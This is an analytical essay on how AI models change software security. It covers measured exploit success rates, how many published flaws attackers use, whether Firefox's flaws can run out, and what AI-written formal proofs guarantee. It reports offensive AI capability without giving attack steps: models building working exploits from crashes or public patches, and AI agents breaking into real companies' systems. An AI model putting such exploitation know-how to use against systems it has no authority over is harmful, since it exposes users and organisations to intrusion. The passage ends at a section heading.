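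The other way is to plant flaws and count how many a system finds. DARPA, the US defence research agency, did this in its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for automated systems that find and patch flaws in open-source programs. In the August 2025 final, the competing systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%).

This is a rare measured hit rate, but it doesn't transfer easily to a bank's server. It pools several systems, so it overstates what any one of them could do. The contestants knew there were flaws to find, and people who plant flaws may choose kinds they already understand. Bajaj and colleagues note that the finalists also found 18 unknown flaws that nobody had planted. The organisers therefore did not know how many real flaws the programs contained, and the 86% applies only to the planted ones. The figure is more than a year old, though, and today's models would probably do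 better on the same test.

### From a flaw to a working exploit

An attacker who has found a flaw still has to turn it into a working attack. Anthropic tested this step on SpiderMonkey, the part of Firefox that runs the programs in web pages. According to Help Net Security, the company gave each model five attempts at each of 50 flaws that people had already found, 250 attempts in all. An attempt succeeded if the model turned a known crash into a way to run any code. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 attempts, or 72%, and partly succeeded in 29 more. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in two.

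The test left out much of a real attack. The model didn't have to find the crashes, and Anthropic had removed defences including the browser's sandbox, which confines a web page's code even after it has taken over the engine. An attacker would normally need at least one more flaw to escape the sandbox in an ordinary copy of Firefox and reach the user's files. So 72% is not the chance that Mythos Preview can break into someone's browser.

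The comparison between the two models is more informative because they faced the same conditions, and it bears on Schneier's claim that Mythos Preview is no better than other models at finding flaws. He may be roughly right. A security firm confirmed 96% of the findings of Aikido Attack, a product that anyone can buy, at about the time Mythos Preview was reaching similar accuracy, though accuracy doesn't measure how many flaws a tool finds or how difficult they are. But the largest improvement was in exploiting flaws.

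Mythos Preview did not keep its lead for long. *SoK* cites another browser-engine test in which GLM 5.3, a downloadable Chinese model released four months after Mythos Preview, built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's success rate was 72% in one test and 14% in another, which also shows how much the rate depends on the test.

Published patches give attackers another starting point, because a patch reveals the flaw it fixes. Mythos Preview used public patches to write browser-engine exploits within hours. An organisation that takes weeks to install an update is exposed for those weeks to anyone with a similar model.

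### How many published flaws attackers use

Attackers do not use most known flaws. VulnCheck (2026) found that by the end of 2025 they had used about 1% of the flaws published that year, and CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* gives the count as 422 out of more than 40,000. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos estimate that attackers ever use at most 6% of flaws. The 2025 figure is lower partly because attackers will start using some of that year's flaws later.

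Garrity reports 1.4% for the first half of 2026, but this is a different kind of figure. It is the number of flaws newly known to be exploited in those months, whatever their age, divided by the number of flaws published in the same months. The ratio was 2.7% in late 2023. It fell because publications grew much faster than newly exploited flaws. Compared with the previous six months, publications rose 45% and newly exploited flaws rose 10%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, almost the same number as in the two previous years.

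Flaws found with AI do not look unusually dangerous so far. Garrity traced 1,061 of them and found attacks on 14, or 1.3%. Attackers had used two of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck had credited to Anthropic by November. But these figures cover only flaws that someone found with AI and then reported. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI keeps quiet about it, and if defenders notice the attack, the record will rarely show that AI found the flaw.

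The low share is also limited reassurance, because an attacker needs only one usable flaw in a system. A bank that runs software with one of the 422 is still exposed, even if the other 40,000 are harmless. But the low share does show that the number of entries in the catalogue is a poor measure of danger. If the catalogue doubles and attackers still use about 200 new flaws a month after publication, defenders have more to sort through but not obviously more attacks to stop.

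### Which limits are shrinking

AI systems often can't tell what a program's owner wants the program to do. Bajaj and colleagues had AI agents examine about 25 web applications. The agents reported more than 200 flaws, each with a working demonstration, but many were false alarms. One agent reported as a flaw that a user could reach another user's data through a shared app, when the business had meant both users to see the same data.

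Judging how serious a flaw is takes the same kind of knowledge. Mythos Preview rated eight of the first 27 Anthropic findings that received CVE numbers as critical, its top rating, and only one kept that rating after outside review. The maintainers of Temporal Server, a program that coordinates long-running tasks, rated one of the other seven low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential to use it. Garrity found that, among the findings both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, compared with 51.3% for maintainers.

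False alarms seem to be getting rarer. Stenberg found most of the AI-written reports to curl invalid in 2025, but by October 2026 he was describing a high volume of good ones, although Anthropic's latest batch disappointed him. Some false alarms will probably persist, because even a much better model can't read a rule that nobody wrote down. Owners can help by writing out their threat model. False alarms are less of a problem for attackers, who can try a flaw and see what it gets them.

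Missing source code is a much weaker barrier to finding flaws than it used to be, and it is getting weaker as the tools improve. Companies often ship programs only as machine code, which Bajaj and his co-authors found models read poorly. So they used a decompiler, which turns machine code back into something like the original source, and found flaws in Windows drivers (programs that control hardware) and in an Apple driver whose source is not public. In one run the decompiler wasn't working, but the model used a cruder tool and still found problems. Decompiled code loses names and other clues, which leads to more wrong guesses, and most of the agents' guesses about Windows drivers were false.

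The evidence on industrial and medical equipment is thinner. These devices run firmware, software built into the hardware, which looks unfamiliar but often contains ordinary open-source parts. The agents in Bajaj's study identified those parts and checked whether the manufacturer had missed known fixes. One Bluetooth component with serious flaws was in about 350 million cars, so an attacker may not need to know much about any particular car. Testing was harder because it required physical equipment. One agent asked the researchers to buy a Bluetooth listening device, recommended specific models, and needed a person to handle the hardware. Techzine reports that Mythos Preview has also completed both of the simulated networks that the UK AI Security Institute uses for testing, one of which imitates an industrial control system. Unfamiliar systems therefore seem to be becoming less of an obstacle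 for AI, but the need to obtain the equipment will probably last longer.

Physical side channels, such as a chip's power consumption, look like the most lasting limit, because someone has to be near the device with measuring equipment, however capable the model is. AI may help to interpret the measurements, but the PQShield executive's expectation of only modest gains seems reasonable. This limit doesn't apply to timing leaks that an attacker can measure over a network, since software can collect those measurements by itself.

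AI's ability to attack defended systems is harder to judge. Bajaj and his colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to attack a Linux kernel with its modern protections switched on. The model worked out the cause of a crash in several hours, then spent two days failing to get past one of the protections, until a human expert found a way round it using an unrelated part of the kernel. The model then did most of the remaining work. The researchers concluded that exploiting complex flaws in a hardened kernel still required human expertise at critical steps. Yet Anthropic has since used a model to turn a known kernel flaw into full control of a machine in less than a day and for under $2,000. The model also used a second flaw, which it had found itself.

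The incidents at Hugging Face and elsewhere show that AI agents can break into real companies' systems. They are weaker evidence of whether an AI could stay unnoticed for months in a network whose staff are looking for it. Lbath and colleagues found no published test of any defence against an AI attacker, so the claim that good monitoring will work against one rests on experience with human attackers. This limit on AI attackers is shrinking, but nobody has measured how fast.

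The last limit is cost, because searching code takes computing time. Help Net Security puts the cost of finding a flaw worth acting on at a few thousand dollars, with no guarantee that it will be severe. That is already cheap compared with human experts, and the cost is falling. In June 2026 the company RunSybil reported matching top results from the AI Cyber Challenge with publicly available models and $600. *SoK* also cites a September report by the company Gambit Security that AI agents broke into hundreds of online retailers for $25 a target. Epoch AI estimates that two years after a given level of AI performance first appears, its price is still falling by a factor of 4.7 a year. At that rate, a search that costs $3,000 now would cost about $640 a year later.

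## Whether software flaws can run out

If searching code keeps getting cheaper, the owners of a program may one day be able to find and fix every flaw in it. An attacker's AI would then find nothing, however good it was, and the practical claim would hold for that program. Whether this can happen depends on how many flaws software contains and how fast programmers add new ones.

### Mozilla's argument

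Mozilla thinks Firefox's flaws can run out. In February 2026 Anthropic sent Mozilla a batch of flaws that Claude had found in the browser's JavaScript engine, and the two then searched the rest of the code together. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* reports that this work turned up 14 high-severity flaws and led to 22 CVEs. Mozilla compared this to the early days of fuzzing, an automated technique that feeds a program huge numbers of strange inputs to make it crash. Fuzzing exposed many old bugs at once, and Mozilla expected AI to do the same across widely used software.

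Firefox 150, released on 21 April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) lists 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla judges severity mostly by the kind of crash and rarely tries to build an exploit, so a high rating doesn't mean that anyone had a working attack.

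Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains what the company thought this meant. TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) attributes the essay to Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer. Holley starts from the long-standing advantage of attackers, who need only one flaw while defenders have to cover the whole program. Fuzzing covers some parts of Firefox well and others badly, and experts found most of the flaws it missed by reading the source code and reasoning about it. There are few such experts. An attacker could have one spend months finding a single flaw, but no defender could put that much effort into every file.

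Holley thinks AI changes this because a model can now do the expert's reading. He writes that Mozilla has found no category or complexity of flaw that humans can find but Mythos Preview can't. Once every flaw that humans can find is easy to find, attackers no longer gain a special advantage from months of work.

Holley doubts that a stronger model will later uncover a further layer of flaws that no human would ever have found. In Mozilla's view, an elite researcher could have found any of the 271 flaws. Holley expects this pattern to last because people designed Firefox in separate parts so that other people could reason about whether it works, which limits its complexity. He concludes that the "defects are finite" and that defenders will soon be able to find them all.

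Holley warns in a footnote that as AI writes more software, programs may grow beyond what people can understand, and flaws could then become more complex at least as fast as AI gets better at finding them. He thinks browsers and operating systems have to stay understandable to humans. His conclusion therefore depends on programmers keeping them that way, which they could stop doing.

The argument seems weakest where Holley infers a ceiling. He is describing an early version of one model, Mythos Preview, and a later model might find flaws that it missed. It is also easy to say, once a flaw is known, that a human could have found it. One of the flaws Mozilla made public was 20 years old. Another was in the code that handles very long tables on web pages, where a counter overflowed if a table grew past 65,535 rows. An expert could certainly have spotted the overflow, but for years neither experts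 nor fuzzers did. Browser users were exposed to it during those years whether or not a human could have found it.

### What later Firefox releases show

In May 2026, Mozilla wrote that it had not yet found all of Firefox's latent flaws, though it was pleased with the trend. It had fixed 20 to 30 security flaws in a typical month of 2025, then 60 to 70 in each of February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Firefox 150.0.1, released a week after Firefox 150, contained 28 more fixes, according to OpenNET's *Обновления Firefox 150.0.1 и Chrome 147.0.7727.137 с устранением критических уязвимостей*.

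Later numbers are harder to interpret because Mozilla changed how it counts. It used to bundle the memory errors that its own staff found. Firefox 150's advisory had three such bundles, which covered 316 flaws under three CVE numbers. Mozilla's (2026) July list for Firefox 153 has 63 entries, three of which are bundles of unstated size. Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026) explains that by October every such error had its own entry. A jump from July's 63 entries to a higher count in October may therefore not mean that Mozilla fixed more flaws.

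Firefox also moved to a two-week release schedule in September, so each version now contains fixes from a shorter period. In *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026), two members of the Firefox team say that many recent releases contained more security fixes, and that they still use AI models to find flaws. They also warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, since companies don't have to request CVEs for flaws they find themselves.

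Three releases since the change are roughly comparable. Firefox 159 fixed 167 flaws on 27 October, according to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026). Firefox 160 fixed more than 100 on 10 November, according to Mynavi News' *「Firefox 160」を試す* (2026), and Firefox 161 fixed 110 on 24 November, according to International Business Times Australia's *Mozilla Releases Firefox 161 With Per-Site VPN Rules, One-Click Fire Button* (2026). Together, November's two main releases fixed at least 210 flaws, which is about half of April's total but at least seven times the number fixed in a typical month of 2025.

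After eight months of searching with AI, Mozilla was still mostly fixing old flaws in Firefox. Mozilla also maintains long-support editions of the browser, which receive security fixes but few other changes. Clubic's *Firefox 159 est là et corrige 167 failles de sécurité* reports that Firefox 159 fixed 167 flaws, while the edition based on Firefox 153, from July 2026, fixed 145 and the one based on Firefox 115, from July 2023, fixed 80. The editions normally share most of their fixes, so it seems that nearly half of the 167 flaws were more than three years old and that at most 22 or so had been introduced since July 2026.

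The old flaws had not run out by late October. The lower numbers in November could be an early sign that they are starting to, but two releases are very little evidence, and the number of fixes also depends on how hard people are looking. OpenAI reported 41 of the flaws fixed in Firefox 159, and 34 of those came from its security agent, which had no credits in Firefox 158. A new searcher can raise the count even while the number of remaining flaws is falling.

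### Dense or sparse

Long before AI could read code, security researchers argued about whether software flaws can run out. Dan Geer, an American security specialist, asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. If they are sparse, each one that defenders fix makes attackers noticeably worse off. If they are dense, fixing one more is "essentially irrelevant to security", in a phrase Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos quote, because the attacker will use another.

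Whether software flaws can run out affects policy. In a 2014 talk, Geer proposed that the US government outbid everyone else for every vulnerability on the market and make them all public. If flaws are sparse, this would soon leave other governments and criminals with very few to exploit, but if flaws are dense, the government would spend a lot of money and hardly reduce the supply.

Eric Rescorla, who co-wrote the internet guidelines on threat models, studied records of reported vulnerabilities and in 2005 reported no clear evidence that finding and fixing flaws was making software better. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos summarise his results as showing a roughly steady pace of discovery. Discovery should slow down as flaws run out, so a steady pace suggests that fixes were removing only a small share of them. However, the pace could also stay steady if more and more people were hunting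 for a dwindling number of flaws.

A year later, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter used a better method. They studied 15 releases of OpenBSD over seven and a half years and separated the flaws present at the start from those that programmers added later. If the original flaws were running out, reports of them should become rarer, even if newer code kept adding flaws. Reports did become rarer, and the decline was statistically significant but slow. The median original flaw took at least 2.6 years to be reported, and 62% of all reported flaws had been there from the start.

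This is good evidence that the old flaws in one carefully maintained program were getting harder to find with the methods of the time. It is weaker evidence of how many were left. The OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found in 2026 was 27 years old, so it had been in the code for about seven years when Ozment and Schechter published, and it stayed there for another twenty. Fuzzing and human reading had slowly exhausted the flaws they could find, and then a new method found one they had missed.

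RAND's study of zero-days supports Geer's worry. Its researchers had access to more than 200 exploits for undisclosed flaws, and estimated that outsiders would discover only about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile within a year. Fixing a flaw hurts only attackers who already have it or would soon have found it. If defenders and attackers seldom find the same flaws, most fixes won't affect the flaws attackers hold.

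Both RAND's estimate and Rescorla's data come from a time when skilled people searched for flaws by hand. A program with 5,000 flaws is dense for a defender who can find 50 a year, but if AI lets the defender find 4,000, an attacker's collection of flaws will not last long. Density in Geer's sense therefore depends on how much effort it takes to find flaws as well as on how many there are. This is the best reason to think Holley could be right even if the pessimists were right in 2005.

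### A program that keeps making flaws

Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos tried to settle the question with a mathematical proof. They wrote a 622-line C program called the Vulnerability Factory. It begins with eleven small functions, each containing one textbook flaw. Each time it runs, it reads a counter, writes the source code of a new module with five more flaws, compiles it and adds one to the counter. The counter also sets details such as the size of a memory buffer, so an attack built for one module will not work on another without changes.

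After *k* runs there are 11 + 5*k* flaws. The total passes a million after 199,998 runs, and enough runs will take it past any finite number. The set of all the flaws the Factory would ever produce is therefore infinite.

The authors reject the objection that the buffer errors in all the modules are really one error deserving one CVE, because the CVE Program's rules give separate entries to separate components. Even if a critic ruled out one of the five kinds of flaw entirely, the other four would still make the total grow without limit. The authors accept that their C program would stop at about 10.7 billion flaws because a real computer's counter has a maximum, so they rest the proof on an idealised computer with unlimited memory.

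The most important objection for Mozilla's claim is that the program contains only eleven flaws when it starts. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos reply that flaws are found in a program's execution paths as well as in its source code, and that some paths run only rarely. They add that if a program can write other programs, what it writes should be attributed to it.

This reply confuses code that seldom runs with code that hasn't been written yet. Firefox has plenty of code that seldom runs, but any flaws there are already in the file on the user's computer, where a patient reader could find them. The Factory's thousandth module isn't on anybody's computer until the thousandth run. The Factory still has a finite number of flaws at any given moment. If a programmer deleted the part that writes new modules, that number could no longer grow past 11 + 5*k*, and she could repair the remaining flaws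 one by one.

So the proof doesn't show that a finished program can hold infinitely many flaws, and the authors don't say it does. They write that it may still be possible to find and patch every vulnerability in one particular, well-engineered piece of software. They also prove that all software taken together has infinitely many flaws, but that follows from counting everything the Factory could ever write, and nobody runs most of that. (Others have argued from the theory of computation that undiscovered flaws are practically unlimited.)

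Holley's statement that the defects are finite is true of any single version of Firefox, because each version has a limited amount of code. If each flaw needs its own repair somewhere in that code, there can only be so many flaws, though a browser with millions of lines could still hold thousands. It is harder to show that defenders will find them all, because Firefox's code keeps changing.

In this respect the Factory is a fair picture of software development. The paper suggests that perhaps every program contains a vulnerability factory that produces different kinds of flaw at different rates. This is surely right if the "program" includes the people who work on it. Programmers add features, replace borrowed components and repair old errors, and they sometimes introduce a new flaw while fixing an old one. Whether flaws run out depends on how quickly people find them compared with how quickly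 new code adds them.

### A pool that refills

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, describes that race with a simple equation. Let *U* be the number of latent flaws in a system. Then

change in *U* per year = new flaws − flaws found − flaws removed in other ways.

The "other ways" include retiring or redesigning old code, and it is simplest to leave them out at first. Faghani assumes that the number of flaws found is proportional to the number there are to find. If *η* is the number of new flaws a year and *r* is the yearly discovery rate, the stock *U* changes by *η* − *rU* each year. It stops changing when *rU* equals *η*, so it settles at *U* = *η*/*r*.

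Suppose the programmers of a bank's software add 100 flaws a year, and their colleagues find and fix 10% of the existing flaws each year. The total settles at 100/0.1 = 1,000, because 10% of 1,000 is 100, the number added each year. If the total started at 2,000, the colleagues would fix 200 in the first year while the programmers added 100, and it would fall towards 1,000. If it started at zero, it would rise towards 1,000.

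If AI makes discovery ten times faster, *r* rises from 0.1 to 1 and the stock settles at 100. But if AI also lets the bank write ten times as much code, with as many flaws per line as before, 1,000 new flaws appear each year and the stock returns to 1,000.

| New flaws a year | Yearly discovery rate | Stock settles at | Flaws found a year | Average time a flaw stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
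| 100 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 years |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 year |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 year |

The starting assumption of 10% is not far from what people have measured. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos cite RAND's finding that zero-days lasted 6.9 years on average, which would correspond to a discovery rate of about 14% a year.

In the last row, the stock of flaws is as large as it was at the start, so an attacker who searches has as much to find. But each flaw survives for one year instead of ten, so an attacker who saves one for later will probably lose it sooner. The bank also has to make ten times as many repairs every year.

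The change from the first row to the second takes several years. When discovery speeds up, the stock is still 1,000, so the bank at first finds flaws at ten times the old rate. It finds about 670 in the first year, 310 in the second and 180 in the third, as the rate falls back toward 100 a year. If its programmers can repair 300 a year, the backlog of known but unrepaired flaws peaks at about 400 after a year and a half, and they don't clear it until more than four years after discovery speeds up. Faghani focused mainly on such backlogs, which grew quickly in his simulations of networks with 260 systems once discovery outpaced repair. The simulations used invented inputs, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't measure any real company.

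Firefox in 2026 looks like the start of this curve, with a surge in the spring and lower but still high numbers in the autumn. This is weak evidence at best, because Mozilla changed its models and methods several times over that period, and outsiders started searching too.

In the first two rows of the table, slow searchers find 100 flaws a year in a program with 1,000 latent flaws, and fast searchers find the same number in a program with only 100. If Firefox's monthly fixes fall back to their 2025 level of 20 or 30, that alone won't show whether the browser has become much safer or whether people have stopped finding the flaws that remain.

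The model is crude and favours the optimists because it treats every flaw as equally easy to find. People find the easy ones first, so discovery slows as the stock shrinks, and the last hundred flaws may take far longer to find than the model predicts. Holley's footnote describes a worse case. If programs grow beyond human understanding, programmers could add flaws faster while each one becomes harder to find. Both changes would increase the stock.

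On the other hand, the model is too pessimistic because it leaves out the other ways of removing flaws. Researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with the shared templates that the browser's trusted code uses to build objects. Instead of fixing these escapes one at a time, Mozilla made the templates unchangeable. When its engineers later read the logs of their searches for flaws, they saw that the AI models had tried this route many times and failed. The redesign had closed off flaws that nobody had yet found, which searching alone can't do.

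Defenders can also reduce the number of new flaws. Mozilla planned to have AI check each change to Firefox as programmers submit it. If such checks caught nine out of ten new flaws, the bank's software would gain 10 a year instead of 100, and even the old discovery rate of 10% would bring the stock down to 100. Finding flaws ten times faster would reduce the stock by the same amount, but early checks would also keep most of the flawed code from reaching users.

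### Estimating how many are left

The number of flaws discovered each year doesn't show how many exist, so defenders need another way to estimate the total. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and later counting how many fish in a new catch are marked. Defenders can do the same with two independent searches of the same code, by counting how many flaws both searches find.

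Suppose the bank gives a frozen copy of its software to two testers, Ana and Ben, who don't talk to each other. Ana finds 60 flaws and Ben finds 50, and 30 flaws are on both lists, so Ben finds half of Ana's flaws. If he finds about half of all the flaws, the total is about 100. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, so here it is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. Ana and Ben find 80 different flaws between them, so about 20 are still undiscovered.

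When the overlap is small, chance can change the estimate a lot. If the two lists had only three flaws in common, the estimate would be 1,000. One more match would lower it to 750, and one fewer would raise it to 1,500.

The method also requires that Ben's chance of finding a flaw not depend on whether Ana found it. This is doubtful for AI models, because many of them learn from much the same text and code and are trained in similar ways, so they probably find and miss the same kinds of mistake. Suppose the software has 200 flaws. Two independent testers who found 60 and 50 of them would share about 15, since 60 × 50 / 200 = 15. Two similar models might share 30. The bank would then estimate the total at 60 × 50 / 30 = 100, and would think 20 flaws remained when there were 120.

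In the extreme case, all 50 of Ben's flaws are also on Ana's list. The estimate is then 60 × 50 / 50 = 60, the number Ana found. The bank would wrongly conclude that no flaws were left, when it had learned only that Ben's methods add nothing to Ana's. Flaws that neither tester could find don't affect the calculation, so the estimate covers only the flaws that similar testers could find.

Testers who specialise in different parts of a program cause the opposite error. Their findings will overlap little however few flaws there are, so the estimate will be too high. Of the 13 sandbox escapes fixed in Firefox 159, Mozilla's team reported 12 and an independent researcher reported the other, while none of OpenAI's 41 flaws was a sandbox escape. It would be safer to have several different kinds of tester, such as a fuzzer, a human team and models from different companies, all search the same parts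 of the code.

Mozilla's published credits can't support such an estimate, because they show who reported a flaw but not who else would have found it. Mozilla's AI system discards findings that duplicate known issues, and a record of those duplicates from different tools would be the right data to use.

### What running out would look like

A fall in the number of fixes would suggest that flaws were running out only if people kept searching as hard as before and counted in the same way. The effort needed to find each new flaw would be a better sign. If Mozilla needed several times as much computing to find each confirmed flaw, with the same model and on the same code, the flaws that model can find would be getting scarce.

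Searching with newer models is a stronger test, because it can show whether few flaws remain or the earlier model just couldn't find them. Mozilla found far more flaws when it moved from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. If each of the next few models, run on the same old version, found only a handful that its predecessors had missed, Holley's ceiling would look real. If one of them found another few hundred, or a kind of flaw that experts struggled to understand even with a demonstration, he would probably be wrong.

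When a program has few old flaws left, most of the flaws people find should also come from recent changes. In Firefox 159, most came from older code.

Attackers would also discover Firefox zero-days less often, pay more for them, and be able to use each one for less time. These effects are hard to observe from outside, but they matter most to users and could appear well before the last flaw is gone.

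The edition based on Firefox 115 may be the best place to look for evidence that flaws can run out. Almost no new code goes into it, so its flaws are a nearly fixed set, much like the original flaws that Ozment and Schechter tracked in OpenBSD. It received 80 fixes on a single day in October 2026. If the number of fixes fell towards zero over many releases while people kept searching with better models, that would be strong evidence that the flaws in a finished program can run out. Mozilla plans to stop updating this edition in March 2027, which may be too soon to tell, but the edition based on Firefox 153 could serve the same purpose afterwards.

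## Whether proof can make a system secure

Even a thorough search for flaws can't show that none are left. A proof can show this for the kinds of flaw it covers, because it applies to every possible input. People disagree about how much security this provides.

Some think proof can make a program secure against any attacker. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* calls two proved programs "in practical terms, bulletproof". One is seL4, the core of an operating system, and the other is CompCert, which translates source code into machine code. Others think no real system is secure, because every proof rests on assumptions and an attacker can look for a false one. Inc. Russia reports that Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing company Antithesis, shares this doubt. He says a proof doesn't protect against failing hardware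 or careless users, and his company found more faults by testing after spending millions of dollars on verification.

### How a proof about a program works

Suppose a bank's software has a function that adds up a list of a customer's *n* transactions, numbered from 0 to *n* − 1. The function sets a counter *i* to 0. As long as *i* < *n*, it reads transaction *i*, adds it to the total and raises *i* by 1. The bank wants to be sure that the function never reads past the end of the list, because the memory there may hold another customer's data.

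Someone first writes this requirement as a precise specification: for every list, whenever the function reads item *i*, 0 ≤ *i* < *n*. They then need a model of the machine, which is a set of rules for what each instruction does. One rule might be that adding 1 to *i* makes it larger by exactly 1, and another might be that the function reads an item only if the test *i* < *n* succeeded.

The proof then has two steps. The counter starts at 0 and only goes up, so it is never negative. Each read comes straight after a successful test, so *i* is below *n* at that moment. Therefore 0 ≤ *i* < *n* at every read, for lists of any length. If the programmer had typed *i* ≤ *n* by mistake, the second step would fail, because the test would also succeed when *i* equals *n* and the function would read an item that doesn't exist.

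Finally, a checker, which is a program with no AI in it, goes through the proof and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. Lean and Rocq are two widely used systems of this kind. Martin Kleppmann, in *Prediction* (2025), argues that this makes proofs an ideal job for language models, because the checker rejects any nonsense a model writes and the model has to try again. He considers it "virtually impossible" to sneak a bad proof past the checker because its core, the kernel, is small. Lean has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written its kernel in several languages, so people can run a proof through more than one version.

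The checker does not test whether the specification and the machine model are adequate. For example, a function that always reports a total of zero meets the bank's specification.

The model can be wrong just as easily. Suppose the real machine keeps the counter in a single byte that holds numbers from −128 to 127. When the counter is at 127 and the function adds 1, it wraps round to −128. With a list of 200 items, the test still succeeds because −128 is less than 200, and the function reads memory from before the start of the list. The proof relied on the counter only going up, which was true only in the model.

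In the 1980s Jon Bentley published a method for searching a sorted list, with a proof on paper that it worked. In 2006 Joshua Bloch reported that his version in Java's standard library, written the same way, failed on lists of about a billion items or more because adding two positions in the list gave a number too large for the machine's integers. The error had been in the library for about nine years.

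### What AI has done to the cost

Proofs about real programs used to need years of expert work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the seL4 proof, finished in 2009, at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Tom's Hardware gives this as twenty years, but a team did the work. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, so the team verified roughly 435 lines per person-year. At that rate, a browser with 20 million lines would take about 46,000 person-years.

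As recently as 2025, AI could do only part of this work. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, by Galois, a company that sells verification, found that Claude Code could complete many hard proof steps by itself but needed a human "project manager".

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, published a much larger project. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work started from existing tests in Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which continuously runs fuzzers on open-source software. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes the fuzzer's input to a library. Claude turned the expected outcome of such a test into a specification, then had to prove that the library survives all inputs, not only those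 the fuzzer tried.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude took a few weeks to prove, for 239 entry points, that the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, and that a typical proof is about 600,000 lines long. Rocq's kernel checks the proofs, so nobody has to read them.

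A program with a bug has no valid proof of safety, so trying to write one can expose the bug. Claude found several bugs this way that years of fuzzing had missed. In one library, a counter could drop below zero while decompressing a file and make the program write outside its memory. Fuzzers mostly try small inputs because those run faster, but a flaw in an image decoder appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Claude also found a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files, and a logic error that let files get around a loading restriction. It repaired bugs and proved the repaired versions safe.

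Anthropic states that the guarantee has limits. The proofs model each program as a single thread, which does one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory. They also rely on models of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most laptops and phones use other processors, for which a compiler produces different machine code, so the proofs don't automatically carry over to them. Where Claude had to repair a library, the proof doesn't cover anyone still running the old version. Anthropic also published specifications for entry points that Claude could not prove correct.

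The property is also much weaker than seL4's. A login library could pass even if it accepted every password, as long as it never crashed. The seL4 team proved that the kernel's C code does exactly what a detailed specification requires, whatever requests it receives from the programs running on it. The original proof assumed that the compiler, start-up code and hardware were correct, and the team later extended it to the compiled kernel.

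Less than three weeks after Anthropic's work, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, came closer to seL4's kind of guarantee. The researchers applied their system to libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. They proved, among other things, that someone who steals a user's keys today can't read yesterday's messages. The proof covers the machine code for Arm processors, so it doesn't depend on a compiler being correct.

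| Project | Lines of proof | Who wrote it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert (2005) | 42,000 | People, in about 3 person-years | Compiled programs behave as their source code requires |
| seL4 (2009) | 200,000 | People, in about 20 person-years | The kernel's code meets its full specification |
| Anthropic and Theorem (2026) | About 180 million | Claude, in a few weeks | No crashes or memory errors at 239 entry points |
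| AlphaProof Code (2026) | About 6.5 million | AI agents with human guidance | Security properties of Signal's encryption library |

A proof's length is a poor measure of how much it guarantees. AI-written proofs about machine code are long because they deal with every instruction.

Proofs have become cheaper, though. Inc. Russia reports that a researcher who later joined the verification start-up &Truth used an AI tool to verify Signal's protocol in half a day for under $500, a job that had earlier taken three specialists five months. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by engineers at Galois, concludes that defenders may no longer have to race to patch each new flaw if they can prove flaws absent. Galois has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound for the kinds of flaw a proof covers, because an attacker's AI won't find them in the proved code however long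 it searches.

Getting such proofs into use is slower. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* treats verifying widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as a lower-risk investment if there are concrete plans to get people to adopt the result. Apple has verified an encryption library, but Apple's specialists are cautious about updating it because the audits take so long, according to Inc. Russia. A proof applies to one version of the code, and Firefox now changes every two weeks. AI may solve this problem too, since Claude could repair a library and write a proof for the new version.

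### Where proved systems fail

Researchers have tested proved software for errors. In 2011 a group at the University of Utah fed randomly generated programs to widely used compilers and found more than 300 bugs. CompCert, a partly proved compiler, had a few, but only in parts that its developers had not proved. The group found no errors in the proved parts after six years of computing time. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington examined three proved systems for keeping data consistent across many computers. They found 16 bugs, which came from the specifications, the verification tools and false assumptions about the surrounding code. They found none in the protocols themselves.

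These results support both camps. The proved code held up very well, and the systems still had bugs.

#### Wrong and incomplete specifications

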